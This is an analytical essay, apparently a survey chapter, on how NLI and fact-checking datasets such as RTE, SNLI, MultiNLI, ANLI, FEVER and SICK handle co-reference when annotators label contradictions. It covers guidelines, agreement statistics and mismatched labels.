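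The first check discards a pair if the main verb of the hypothesis, which is the root of its graph, has no match in the premise. De Marneffe and colleagues exempted verbs that express a relation between entities, because a premise can express the same relation without a verb, as when "John of IBM" supports "John works for IBM". The check relies on RTE hypotheses being short and simple, with one main claim each. De Marneffe and colleagues did not expect this to hold for ordinary text, where either sentence might be the longer one.

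De Marneffe and colleagues therefore added a check on topicality, meaning what a sentence is about. The system scores each sentence in a pair by how many of its noun phrases have a match in the other, adjusted for length, and keeps the pair if either score passes a threshold. Linguists have proposed that a phrase's position in a sentence affects how topical it is, and an early version of the score weighted noun phrases by position. The weighting did not help, so they dropped it. They also ignored dates, which often set the scene rather than name the topic, although including them made no significant difference.

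The team tested the filter on the RTE-3 development set. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are contradictions, and recall is the share of all contradictions that the system flags. The percentages below are as published, and the counts are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce them.

| Filter | Pairs flagged | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 27 | 22 | 55.10% | 32.93% |
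| Root | 44 | 27 | 17 | 61.36% | 32.93% |
| Root and topicality | 42 | 26 | 16 | 61.90% | 31.71% |

The root test removed five false contradictions and no real ones. Adding topicality removed one more false contradiction and one real one. The whole improvement in precision, 6.8 percentage points, therefore comes from six fewer mistakes among 800 pairs. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 41.2% to 42.9% with the root test and fell back to 41.9% with both.

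These counts imply 82 contradictions in the development set, but de Marneffe and colleagues elsewhere list 80, and in their breakdown by type the final system finds 26 of 80. They do not explain the difference, which changes recall by less than a percentage point and does not affect precision.

Six pairs are only weak evidence that the filter worked, especially as the team developed the system on the same data. They did not report what the filter contributed on new data, where the system as a whole did much worse. On the RTE-3 test set it had 22.95% precision and 19.44% recall, or 14 correct pairs out of 61 flagged. The 12 entries in the official pilot averaged 10.72% precision and 11.69% recall, so the system still did well for its time. The argument for needing a filter does not depend on these results, because the Pluto pair would be a false contradiction however well a particular filter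 performed.

### How common the event is

The filter let through a pair about attacks on the Iraqi army. In the premise, a bombing on a Friday near Beiji killed five soldiers in a convoy. In the hypothesis, gunmen attacked a convoy near Adhaim on a Saturday and killed three. Both sentences mention soldiers, a convoy and deaths, so a program that matches words would treat them as similar. De Marneffe and colleagues pointed out that attacks in Iraq were so frequent at the time that the two reports probably described different attacks. They contrasted this pair with "President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas" and "Kennedy's murder occurred in Washington", which must describe the same event and therefore contradict each other.

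A simple model shows how much frequency can matter. Suppose *n* events fit the description that two reports share, and each report is equally likely to be about any of them. The chance that both are about the same event is then 1/*n*. Let *e* be the probability that two reports of the same event name different places by mistake, and *d* the probability that two different events happened in different places. If the reports name different places, the odds that they describe the same event are *e* to (*n* − 1)*d*.

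If *e* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.9, the odds that the reports are about the same event are 1 to 18 when there were two such events, and 1 to 342 when there were twenty. When there was only one, the reports must be about the same event, and the difference in place must be a mistake. Most of the change comes between one event and two. The odds depend on how many events fit the *shared* description, so the relevant number for the Kennedy pair is how many times that man was murdered, rather than how many presidents have been murdered.

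For RTE pairs, the chance that a hypothesis concerns the premise's event is higher than the model's 1/*n*, because the compilers did not match sentences at random. Even so, this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the label on the football pair. Far more women wanted to watch Euro 2004 than there were attacks on Iraqi convoys, so a sentence about "a woman" who wanted to watch is very unlikely to be about the woman with the knife. De Marneffe and colleagues told annotators to consider frequency when identifying events but gave them no such advice for noun phrases. An annotator could therefore reach opposite labels for the football pair depending on whether they considered the woman or the events.

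De Marneffe and colleagues' later paper has a similar difficulty. In it, they pair the ferry hypothesis about 100 or more deaths with a premise about more than 2,000 deaths in the Johnstown Flood, and treat the two as unrelated. That is clearly right, because the premise names a flood, not a ferry accident. In the earlier ferry pair, neither text named the accident, so the contradiction label relied on less evidence and more on the default assumption that both texts described the same event.

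Names don't always identify the event either. The Kennedy hypothesis mentions only "Kennedy's murder", which could also refer to the assassination of the president's brother Robert in Los Angeles in 1968. Most readers will think of the president because the premise mentions him, so this example also relies on the noun-phrase rule.

### Contradictions gathered from the Web

Ambiguous names became a central problem when researchers stopped using hand-picked pairs. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It’s a Contradiction—No, it’s Not*, collected apparent contradictions automatically from the Web and found that nearly all were consistent.

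They began with a definition that makes the extra assumptions explicit. Let T and H be two statements that are consistent on their own, and let K be background knowledge. With ⊨ for "entails", T and H contradict each other in the context of K if

((K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H) ∨ ((K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T).

In words, K together with one statement rules out the other. The two halves are logically equivalent, since each holds exactly when K, T and H cannot all be true. For "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna", as in the boat derivation, K must include the facts that both sentences refer to the same Mozart, that a person has only one birthplace, and that the two cities are incompatible locations. De Marneffe and colleagues had annotators assume a shared referent by default, but Ritter and colleagues required their system, AuContraire, to establish it from evidence.

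AuContraire used claims that another program had extracted from 117 million Web pages. Each had the form R(x, y), where R is a relation, x its subject and y its value, as in *was born in*(Mozart, Salzburg). The researchers restricted the system to functional relations, which allow only one value per subject, so a shared entity is generally enough for claims with different values to contradict each other. But they did not know in advance which relations were functional or which names belonged to several people. If Web pages give both 1883 and 1997 as John Smith's year of birth, either the relation is not functional or the pages describe two people with the same name.

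#### Estimating relations and names together

For each relation and name, the system counted how often each value occurred. Mozart's birthplace was Salzburg in 66 extractions, Germany in three and Vienna in one, which suggests one correct answer and a few errors. For places where Mozart lived, the counts were 20 for Vienna, 13 for Prague and five for Salzburg, as one would expect of a relation that allows several values. John Adams's birthplace was Braintree 12 times, Quincy ten times and Worcester eight times. Ritter and colleagues attributed this spread to several men sharing the name, but part of it arises because the second US president was born in a part of Braintree that is now in Quincy.

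The system turned these patterns into probabilities as follows.

1. For a relation R and name x, let *n* be the number of extractions and *k* the count of the most frequent value. For Mozart's birthplace, *n* is 70 and *k* is 66.
2. If R is functional for x and x is unambiguous, there is one right answer. Assuming that the most frequent value is right, *k* follows a binomial distribution, C(*n*, *k*)*p*^*k*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the accuracy of the extractions.
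3. Otherwise *k* tends to be smaller, and the researchers modelled its share of *n* with a distribution fitted to a sample of the data. Comparing the two possibilities gives a probability, P(R, x), that the relation is functional for this name and the name is unambiguous.
4. The score of each relation is the average of P(R, x) over all names, with more weight on names that seem unambiguous.
5. The score of each name is the average of P(R, x) over all relations, with more weight on relations that seem functional.
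6. The system repeats steps 4 and 5 until the scores settle.

The weights let the system attribute scattered values to either the name or the relation. Suppose P is 0.95 for Mozart's birthplace and 0.05 for John Smith's. A plain average would give "was born in" a score of 0.5. If Mozart's name has a weight of 0.9 and John Smith's a weight of 0.1, because John Smith also seems to have several places of death and several employers' founding dates, the score is 0.86. The system then attributes John Smith's scattered birthplaces mainly to the name.

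The scores settled after five rounds. Estimating the scores jointly rather than separately increased the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of performance across all thresholds, by 19% for finding functional relations and by 31% for finding unambiguous names. The researchers kept the 20 highest-scoring relations out of 1,000, but only 75% of those were functional.

#### How few conflicts were real

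Ritter and colleagues then examined a tenth of the cases in which one of these 20 relations gave a name more than one value, which produced 8,844 candidate pairs. They labelled the pairs by reading the original sentences, not just the extracted words, and in unclear cases they consulted the source pages, Wikipedia and search engines. Only 110 pairs, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions.

Many of the other pairs were compatible statements about the same person, not cases of mistaken identity. Mozart can have died of both renal failure and kidney disease, or been born in both Salzburg and Austria, and somebody can be born both in a city and in 1827. The 1.2% figure also depends on the counting method. A name with *m* different values produces *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so a name that many people share contributes far more pairs than a name with two values. However, the researchers had already discarded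 every case with more than 20 values because the name was almost certainly ambiguous. Keeping those cases would probably have made the share of genuine contradictions even smaller.

This rarity makes it much harder to build a useful detector. On an artificial set in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions, AuContraire had 92% precision at 51% recall. If only 1.2% of the pairs were genuine, a detector with the same error rates would be right about one in eight of the contradictions it reported. AuContraire reached 62% precision on the Web data, but only by lowering its recall to 19%. High accuracy on balanced collections such as the one Harabagiu and colleagues built is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary text.

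AuContraire's best F-score on the Web data came at 48% precision and 29% recall, which corresponds to about 32 genuine contradictions and 35 false ones. Ritter and colleagues checked the false ones by hand and found that ambiguous names caused 49% of them, or about 17 pairs. Missing information that one place was part of another caused 34%, missed synonyms caused 14%, and faulty extraction caused 3%.

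The 49% applies only to the errors that remained after the system's filtering. The researchers gave no such breakdown for the 8,734 apparent contradictions that were not genuine, so the figure cannot be extended to them. Names remained a major obstacle even for a system designed to detect ambiguous ones. Place names were also a problem, because AuContraire's geographical dictionary contained only 41% of the locations in the data, and many of those matches were to a different place with the same name.

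## How SNLI and MultiNLI had writers assume a shared scene

De Marneffe, Ritter and their colleagues started from existing sentences and had to work out whether two of them were about the same thing. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues instead had people write the second sentence of each pair, and designed the task so that both sentences would describe one scene.

Nearly all the premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowdworkers wrote for some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then wrote the hypotheses.

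1. The worker reads a caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field." The instructions explain that it belongs to a photo, which the worker does not see.
2. Using only the caption and general knowledge, the worker writes another caption that is definitely a true description of the photo, such as "There are animals outdoors." This makes an entailment pair.
3. The worker writes a caption that might be true of the photo, such as "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This makes a neutral pair.
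4. The worker writes a caption that is definitely false of the photo, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch." This makes a contradiction pair.

### What "of the photo" adds

These instructions do not mention reference, but they introduce the co-reference assumption by having the worker decide whether the first and last captions could both be true *of the photo*. Without that phrase, both could be true, because two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch.

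Let P(x) mean that the premise correctly describes photo x, and H(x) that the hypothesis does. The pair is an entailment if ∀x (P(x) → H(x)), and a contradiction if ∀x (P(x) → ¬H(x)). It is neutral if the hypothesis fits some of the photos that the premise fits but not others. The premise and hypothesis are both applied to the same x, so we don't need to add a premise like s = t, which we used in the boat derivation to connect two separate sentences.

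The x stands for any photo that fits the caption, not just the one on Flickr. Bowman and colleagues left the images out so that a reader could recover each label from the text alone. Using the photos would have changed many labels. *e-ViL* (2021) relabelled part of a dataset that replaces SNLI's premise captions with the photos, and changed 39% of the neutral labels to entailment or contradiction. A photo can show whether the dogs are chasing a stick when the caption doesn't say.

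Two captions of the same photo may describe different dogs, since one photo can contain several. The instructions explain the couch example by saying that the dogs can't be both running and sitting, which assumes that "the pets" are those dogs. Bowman and colleagues argued in a footnote that a worker given "A dog is lying in the grass" can reasonably assume the dog is the photo's main subject, with probably no other dogs in view, and so write contradictions about that dog. They described the problems of co-reference as "not completely solved, but greatly mitigated".

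Even when both sentences describe the same photo, it can be unclear which person the hypothesis is about. In one pair that Bowman and colleagues printed, the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". All five annotators called this a contradiction. But the figure could also be a man, perhaps a guard asleep at his post, in which case both captions fit one photo. The annotators presumably took "the man" to be the inspector because he is the subject of the premise and the only person it calls a man. Bowman and colleagues noticed that caption writers usually made the focus of the photo the grammatical subject, and that hypothesis writers generally kept to the same topic. These habits often settle which person or animal a hypothesis is about when the prompt does not.

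### The race car and the lonely road

The photo also explains why all five annotators saw a contradiction between the race car starting up in front of a crowd and the man driving down a lonely road. The car is only starting up, so it is not yet driving down a road. One photo could fit both captions if it showed somebody else driving along an empty hillside road behind the track, but few people would choose that caption for it. Under de Marneffe and colleagues' looser definition, the pair is a contradiction.

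Without the shared photo, Chen and colleagues' neutral label for the pair would be right even if we knew the car and driver were the same, because a racing driver can start his car in front of a crowd in the afternoon and drive it down a lonely road that evening. The contradiction therefore depends on a shared time as well as shared referents. A photo supplies the shared time because it captures a single moment. If the workers had described a video instead, both sentences could have been true.

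### Captions of unrelated scenes

The sentences in the race car pair both involve driving, but by the same reasoning a hypothesis about something unrelated can also count as a contradiction, because one photo could not show both scenes. Bowman and colleagues accepted this in their slides on the corpus. They turned the sentences about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment and the sandwich into captions and reasoned that the pair is a contradiction because the captions must belong to different photos.

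Labelling two unrelated sentences a contradiction seems absurd when they report events, but it is sensible when they are captions for the same photo. Anyone shown "A man eating a sandwich for lunch" under a photo of a judge's appointment would say that the caption was wrong. The disadvantage is that the label then covers both pairs that make incompatible claims about one thing and pairs that just describe scenes that don't belong in the same picture.

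Some unrelated captions are neutral rather than contradictory. "A dog is asleep" and "A woman is washing dishes" could both describe a photo of a kitchen, so a careful annotator would call the pair neutral. The annotator could call it a contradiction only by assuming that the premise mentions everything important in the photo. In a borderline case from the slides, the premise describes a man selling donuts to a customer at a world exhibition, and the hypothesis is "A woman drinks her coffee in a small cafe". The two sentences conflict only if we assume that the photo shows one place and that an exhibition stall is not a small cafe.

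It is not clear how many SNLI contradictions are like this. Bowman and colleagues observed that contradictory hypotheses were "often (but not always)" related to their premises but gave no number, and published counts are hard to find. Two other measurements are relevant, but neither shows how many there are.

- Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, measured what share of a hypothesis's words also appear in its premise, ignoring very common words. In SNLI's training data the average was 59% for entailments, 41% for neutral pairs and 33% for contradictions. Unrelated captions would lower the last figure, but so would closely related contradictions, which often work by replacing a word.
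- Chen and colleagues found ambiguous reference in about 47% of 500 SNLI pairs. Their sample covers all three labels, and a pair can be ambiguous even though both sentences concern the same topic. It also came from a collection that other researchers had built to study disagreement, so it may not be typical of SNLI.

### Agreement on SNLI

To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of nearly 57,000 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus. Each of these pairs then had five labels, including the writer's own, and a label chosen by at least three of the five became the official or "gold" label. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and 2% had no majority. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment, 0.60 for neutral and 0.70 overall.

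The checkers worked from instructions similar to the writers', so these figures measure how consistently people label captions when told to imagine one photo. We would expect the high figure for contradiction if the photo settles most questions of reference, but we cannot tell from it how the same people would label the sentences without the photo.

Annotators may also have disagreed about something other than reference. Five annotators used all three labels for "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". They probably all pictured one woman, but disagreed about how much they could infer about her costume from the premise. Neutral pairs may have had the lowest kappa because neutral lies between entailment and contradiction, so an annotator can lean toward either one.

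The rule about the photo is in the instructions rather than the sentences, so anyone collecting new annotations of SNLI has to state it again. The annotator guidelines for *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) stated that the premise was an image caption and that a contradictory hypothesis was definitely a false description of that image.

### MultiNLI replaces the photo with a situation

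*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to text without pictures. Its corpus, MultiNLI, contains 433,000 sentence pairs. The premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

MultiNLI's prompt for written non-fiction told workers that they would read a line describing "a situation or event". They then wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in the line, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The phrase "about the situation or event in the line" replaces SNLI's "of the photo" and has much the same effect, because a hypothesis must concern the premise's situation before it can be incorrect about it.

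However, the two phrases treat unrelated sentences differently. A caption about a sandwich is false of a photo of a judge's appointment, but a sentence about a sandwich isn't obviously *incorrect about* the appointment, because it isn't about the appointment. The MultiNLI prompt, read literally, therefore gives workers less reason to write unrelated sentences as contradictions. The MultiNLI paper's definition is looser. It counts a hypothesis as contradictory if it is "necessarily false or inappropriate" whenever the premise is true, and an irrelevant sentence could well be inappropriate.

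A situation also has vaguer limits than a photo. One premise, from a face-to-face conversation, is "Met my first girlfriend that way", and its hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The sentences conflict if the same person is speaking and "later" means after the occasion in the premise. Three of the four checkers chose contradiction and one chose neutral.

Williams and colleagues had expected trouble of this sort. They repeated the boat example and doubted that anyone could write explicit rules about co-reference that untrained annotators would understand. They also saw no reason to assume that a method based on concrete images would work for abstract writing such as government documents. After a period of trial and error and discussions with the annotators, they settled on five prompts for different genres, each with its own examples, and were "surprised to find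 that this is not a major issue". As evidence they gave agreement figures nearly identical to SNLI's:

| Measure | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels matching the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label the same as the writer's | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No majority for any label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Williams and colleagues did not publish kappas for MultiNLI, but SNLI and MultiNLI both have roughly equal numbers of each label, so their agreement percentages are reasonably comparable. In MultiNLI, agreement with the gold label ranged from 87.1% for *Slate* articles to 90.1% for letters and the 11 September report. Government documents, the example they had worried about, were near the bottom at 87.4%, but the drop was small.

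### Whether agreement shows a shared rule

Williams and colleagues took the figures to suggest that their annotators "agreed on a single task definition". Another possibility is that the writers rarely produced pairs in which reference was in doubt.

People asked to write a false sentence about a premise usually keep its subject and change a detail. In one pair from the telephone conversations, a speaker says that someone else noticed something and that it was really funny. The hypothesis is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all", and all four checkers called it a contradiction. Annotators would choose this label whether they always assumed co-reference, assumed it only for closely matching sentences, or had never considered the question. We therefore can't infer from agreement on such pairs which policy people were following, or whether they had one.

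The checking procedure could also have led workers to share an unwritten labelling policy. Williams and colleagues labelled 1% of the checking pairs themselves and paid workers a dollar for each label that matched theirs, which gave workers a reason to learn how the researchers handled doubtful cases.

A better test would use sentences that nobody wrote in response to each other, and Lai and colleagues' dataset comes close. Each of its 10,000 items has four premises, which are captions that different people wrote for the same Flickr30k photo. The hypothesis is a shortened version of either that photo's fifth caption or a caption of a random, unrelated photo. Annotators decided whether the hypothesis could describe the same scene as the four premises.

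Lai and colleagues also stated the rule that SNLI leaves implicit. They told annotators to answer "No", which became the contradiction label, if the captions and the hypothesis contradicted each other *or* appeared to describe "two completely separate events". Contradictions make up 41.6% of the training data, compared with a third in SNLI.

On average, 70% of the annotators' labels matched the final label, much lower than SNLI's 89%. The figure was 82% for entailments and 78% for contradictions, but only 42% for neutral items. In 16% of the items, the five annotators split three to two between entailment and contradiction, so they disagreed about whether the hypothesis fitted the scene.

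This suggests that a good part of the agreement in SNLI and MultiNLI comes from the people who wrote the hypotheses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Lai and colleagues deliberately chose hypotheses that shared few words with the premises and accepted "very probably" where SNLI required "definitely". They also settled the most divided items by hand, so a final label was not always the majority's. Agreement on contradictions was still fairly high, perhaps because the instructions covered separate events, but the researchers did not test a version without that rule.

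Even with the rule, annotators had to make assumptions about people. Lai and colleagues examined 100 items, including 40 contradictions, and classed 25 of the 40 as depending on actions that the same person can't perform at once. In one, the premise describes a woman in a red vest working at a computer, and the hypothesis is "Lady doing yoga". This is a contradiction only if the photo shows just one woman, or if a caption would have mentioned a second.

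The captions also show that texts about the same scene can disagree. The instructions warned that the four captions might differ slightly, although their writers had all seen the same photo. In one item, two captions put the person in a kayak and another in a canoe. An annotator who took every such difference as a sign of separate scenes would often be wrong.

### What later datasets told annotators about reference

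*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) kept the writing task but gave workers a passage of several sentences and a target label, and rewarded them for hypotheses that a model mislabelled. Each worker wrote hypotheses until the model got one wrong or the attempts ran out. Other workers then checked the pairs the model had got wrong. The label descriptions were "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the context. They mention neither a photo nor a situation, so annotators have to decide questions of reference themselves.

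Chen and colleagues suggested that ANLI arguably enforced the co-reference assumption least of the five datasets they studied. That may be true of the instructions, but workers still wrote each hypothesis for a particular passage, and many hypotheses repeat a full name from it. Nie and colleagues reported kappas between 0.68 and 0.72 for the three rounds of collection, close to SNLI's 0.70.

One ANLI writer used an ambiguous name. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The hypothesis contradicts itself if the title refers to one film, but the writer, working in 2019, meant both films and labelled the pair an entailment. Two checkers agreed, while the model predicted contradiction. These annotators were evidently willing to let one name refer to two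 films when the passage mentioned both.

Writers could also assume that only the passage's description applied to its topic. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) has a tag for such pairs. An ANLI pair about melee weapons seems to depend on this assumption. The passage defines them as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, and the writer treated "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction. One of the three checkers chose neutral, perhaps because a spear can also be thrown.

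The fact-checking dataset *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) dealt with reference more directly. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and were told to name the subject instead of using "he", "she" or "the country". Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They knew which Wikipedia page the claim was about and could use its title to work out what an evidence sentence referred to.

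This information did not always stay with the evidence. Thorne and colleagues gave the example claim "David Beckham was with United." An annotator would readily accept a sentence about Beckham playing for Manchester United as support, although Wikipedia has many other Uniteds, including an airline. The annotation tool didn't record when an annotator had relied on a page title. If a dataset builder later turns the claim and its evidence into an NLI pair, the pair may lack the information that established what the claim referred to.

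FEVER's annotators also had guidance on claims that could both be true of one person. They were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as lacking enough information, even beside a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. A later dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), reversed this by having annotators label a claim refuted if it would mislead them, given the evidence. The annotators know who Shakira is in both cases, but the two datasets differ in how strongly the texts have to conflict.

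Chen and colleagues also studied VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset. They base their explanation of how annotators came to assume co-reference on the writing tasks for SNLI and MultiNLI, so it does not show what VitaminC's annotators were told.

FEVER and SNLI can label unrelated sentences differently. FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for claims they labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues had to find sentences to pair with these claims when they trained their models. One of their methods was to pick a random sentence from Wikipedia. Those pairs kept the label "not enough information", the counterpart of neutral, whereas an unrelated caption in SNLI can be labelled a contradiction. A model trained on both datasets would see unrelated sentences under both labels, with nothing in the text to indicate which rule applied.

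## How annotators label when no rule about reference is given

The annotators of SICK, which Marco Marelli and colleagues released in 2014, had to settle questions of reference on their own. SICK's sentences come from picture captions, as SNLI's do. Marelli's team simplified the captions, rewrote them to produce pairs and sent the pairs to workers on Mechanical Turk. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues report in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019) that the workers received one example of each label instead of strict definitions, and that nobody mentioned pictures to them.

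People who caption a photo usually introduce whatever is in it with "a". Many SICK pairs therefore have "a man" or "a woman" in both sentences, and a reader who doesn't know about the photo has no particular reason to think they are the same person. For example, annotators labelled "A woman is carrying a bag" and its negation as neutral. That label is right if the sentences are about two women, but Kalouli and colleagues consider it a failure of the annotation process and think the pair should be a contradiction.

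### Labels that depend on the order of the sentences

Under any fixed policy about reference, a contradiction should stay a contradiction when the sentences are swapped. Kalouli and colleagues found 611 pairs in SICK, out of 9,840, that fail this test:

- In 327 pairs, annotators judged that the first sentence contradicts the second, but that the second is neutral towards the first.
- In 276 pairs, it was the other way round.
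- In 8 pairs, one order was an entailment and the other a contradiction.

About 6% of the pairs in SICK fail the test, but that figure understates the problem, because more than half of the pairs are neutral and a pair that is neutral in both orders can't fail. The share must be considerably higher among pairs that annotators called a contradiction in at least one order.

The test also misses pairs whose labels match only by chance. No annotator judged the same pair in both orders, so the two labels come from different people. Suppose they are in effect guessing about reference, and each order is independently labelled contradiction with probability *q* and neutral otherwise. The labels then differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half. So if guesswork produced the mismatched labels, there should be at least as many pairs whose labels match by chance.

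Kalouli and colleagues attribute much of the problem to articles such as "a". Their example is the pair "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and "A fearful little boy is on the ground". One boy can't be in both places, but "a" normally introduces somebody new, so annotators tended to assume two boys and label the pair neutral.

The articles might make an annotator hesitate, but they don't explain why the order matters, since "a fearful little boy" appears in both sentences and the argument for two boys is equally strong in either order. The mismatches more likely arose because some annotators took the articles to mean two boys and others pictured one, so the label for each order depended on which view was more common among the people who saw it.

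The choice between "a" and "the" can't fully explain the mismatched labels, because some pairs with "the" have them too. Annotators labelled the pair "The blond girl is dancing behind the sound equipment" and "The blond girl is dancing in front of the sound equipment" as a contradiction in one order and as neutral in the other. Kalouli and colleagues treated this as a plain error and guessed that some annotators had imagined two observers standing on different sides of the equipment.

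We can't tell how many of the 611 mismatches come from doubts about reference. Kalouli and colleagues removed some pairs because they were ungrammatical, made no sense or seemed mislabelled, and attributed the confusion over the remaining 520 to flaws in how SICK was built. They chose not to count these errors by cause because many pairs had more than one thing wrong.

### Repairing the labels

Kalouli and colleagues corrected the labels with the default rule described earlier, which assumes co-reference only if each sentence has a single verb and the two are close in meaning. "A man is getting off the car" and "A man is getting into a car" meet both conditions. If the sentences describe the same man and the same event, he can't be doing both, so the corrected label is contradiction.

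The pair "There is no man singing and playing the guitar" and "A man is playing a guitar" fails the first test because one sentence has two verbs, and Kalouli and colleagues labelled it neutral. That label is right even without the test, since a man who plays without singing makes both sentences true. In other cases the label depends only on the test. "Neutral" can therefore mean either that the sentences are compatible or that the correctors declined to compare them, and a user of the corrected labels can't tell which.

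Kalouli and colleagues called ignoring the difference between "a" and "the" a linguistically bad compromise, and they accepted that they would lose some usable pairs as incomparable. They could have avoided the compromise by changing "a" to "the" in the sentences, but they thought the result would no longer be SICK. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues tried a different scheme when they re-annotated SICK in 2023.

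### Whether a stated rule is enough

The repair relied on a few experts who had practised together. In the 2019 study, Kalouli and colleagues instead gave a rule to 12 graduate students in computer science and linguistics at the University of Colorado Boulder. The students labelled 224 SICK pairs in both orders, with three students for each order, and wrote a short reason for each label.

The instructions were much more explicit than SICK's. Students were to imagine the first sentence as the caption of a picture, and to ignore differences between "a" and "the". If one sentence was about a man in red pants walking and the other about a man in red pants running, they were to assume that both described the same man and the same event.

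The students' labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time on average. The researchers marked the pairs in which they found it hard to assume that both sentences referred to the same people or events, which were roughly a quarter of the data. Average agreement was lower on the marked pairs (62.45%) than on the others (77.27%).

With three annotators, agreement on a judgment is 100% if all three chose the same label, 33% if two did and zero if all three chose different labels. If at least two students agreed on every judgment, the averages mean that all three agreed on about 44% of the marked cases and 66% of the rest.

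The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.04), but it may overstate the effect of reference. The researchers had already seen the students' labels and reasons when they marked the pairs, so they may have been more likely to see a difficulty where they remembered a disagreement. Agreement was even lower, at 59.60%, on pairs that involved what the researchers called "loose definitions", such as whether a grassy hill counts as the side of a mountain, than on pairs that involved reference.

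Some students labelled "Two sumo ringers are fighting" and "A man is riding a water toy in the water" a contradiction, writing that "the subjects and activities are completely different". Kalouli and colleagues wanted the label to be neutral, reasoning that contradiction requires co-reference and nothing connects the wrestlers with the man on the water toy. They thought they had made this requirement clear by telling students that the first sentence was all they knew about the world of the picture.

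But that instruction can support either label. If students take the first sentence as all they know about the picture, the picture may also contain a man on a water toy, and the pair is neutral. If they take it as a complete description of the picture, there is no such man, and the pair is a contradiction. The students who chose contradiction were reasoning much as SNLI's designers did about the judge and the sandwich. They may have followed the picture rule faithfully and still chosen a label it wasn't meant to produce.

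Other students resisted the assumption. In one pair, one sentence describes a girl getting a tattoo removed from her hand, and the other describes a girl getting a tattoo on her hand. Two students chose contradiction, and a third chose neutral because the girl "could be getting both at the same time". The third student accepted that the sentences were about the same girl but not that they were about the same event.

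### Comparing guidelines with no guidelines

Everyone in the 2019 study had the same instructions, so it can't show how people would have labelled the pairs without them. Kalouli, Real and colleagues made that comparison in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, with nine graduate students in three groups of three. Every group labelled the same 100 pairs, 50 from SICK and 50 from SNLI. One group used SNLI's guidelines, adapted for judging finished pairs, another used the guidelines from the 2019 study, and the third had only a sentence or two explaining the three labels.

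The researchers chose half the pairs because they expected easy agreement, and the other half because they expected controversy over reference, loose definitions or the order of the sentences. Students also rated how hard they found each pair, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Guidelines | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's | 72.1% | 51.9% | 2.14 |
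| From the 2019 study | 76.7% | 52.5% | 1.95 |
| None | 50.8% | 38.9% | 1.50 |

Students agreed much more with either set of guidelines than with none. The choice between the two made little difference by this measure, even though the 2019 guidelines explicitly tell annotators to assume the same person and event. The 2019 guidelines did better when the researchers instead used the students' own ratings to decide which pairs were controversial. Agreement on those pairs was 35.3%, against 20.6% with SNLI's guidelines and 23.3% with none. These figures are harder to compare because each group had a different set of controversial pairs.

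The group without guidelines found the task easiest and agreed least. We would expect this if each student settled questions of reference without noticing them, for example by picturing one boy rather than two.

Surprisingly, guidelines raised agreement more on the clear-cut pairs (by 21 to 26 percentage points) than on the controversial ones (by about 13). One of the clear-cut examples may explain why. The researchers gave "A woman holding a boombox" and "A man holding a boombox" as a clear-cut contradiction, but the sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same person. SICK does not treat a similar pair, about a man and a woman cutting a tomato, as a contradiction. The boombox pair is probably clear-cut to people who have learned to assume that both sentences describe one picture, and much less so to anyone else. If other clear-cut pairs were like it, the experiment underestimates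 how much a rule about reference helps with pairs that researchers expect to be controversial because of reference, since some of the improvement was counted under the clear-cut pairs.

The experiment was small, with three people in a group, so one unusual student could change the results a good deal. The researchers also gave no separate figures for the pairs that were controversial because of reference, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the co-reference rule rather than the rest of the guidelines.

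Kalouli and colleagues took the results as evidence against a view they attribute to Christopher Manning, that annotators should judge as naturally as possible. The low agreement in the group without guidelines does count against this view if the aim is a single label for each pair. But guidelines can raise agreement by getting everybody to adopt the same convention, which doesn't show that the convention matches how people read. If the aim is to find out how people understand two sentences, that group's disagreement is part of the finding.

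### A hundred labels for each pair

Three labels are too few to show how annotators' opinions divide on a pair. For the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of a selection of pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. According to Chen and colleagues, the ChaosNLI annotators were not explicitly told to assume co-reference and used their own judgment.

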